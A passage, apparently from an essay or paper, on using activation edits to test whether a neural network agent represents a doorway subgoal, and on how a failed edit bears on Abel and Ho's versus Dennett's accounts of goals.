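If the edit would succeed in 95% of the cases where the network represents the subgoal, a failure lowers the probability that it does from 0.5 to about 0.05. The researcher can estimate this success rate by making the same kind of edit to something that certainly guides the agent, such as the exit's location in a task where the agent reliably finds the exit wherever it is placed. Editing more of the network also makes a failure more informative. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) replaces the activations at one position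 in every layer, so the edit reaches any relevant information at that position, whichever layer holds it.

Even a convincing failure to find a representation of the doorway would count heavily against its being a goal only on accounts like Abel and Ho's. It would matter much less on Dennett's account, which doesn't depend on what researchers find inside the network.
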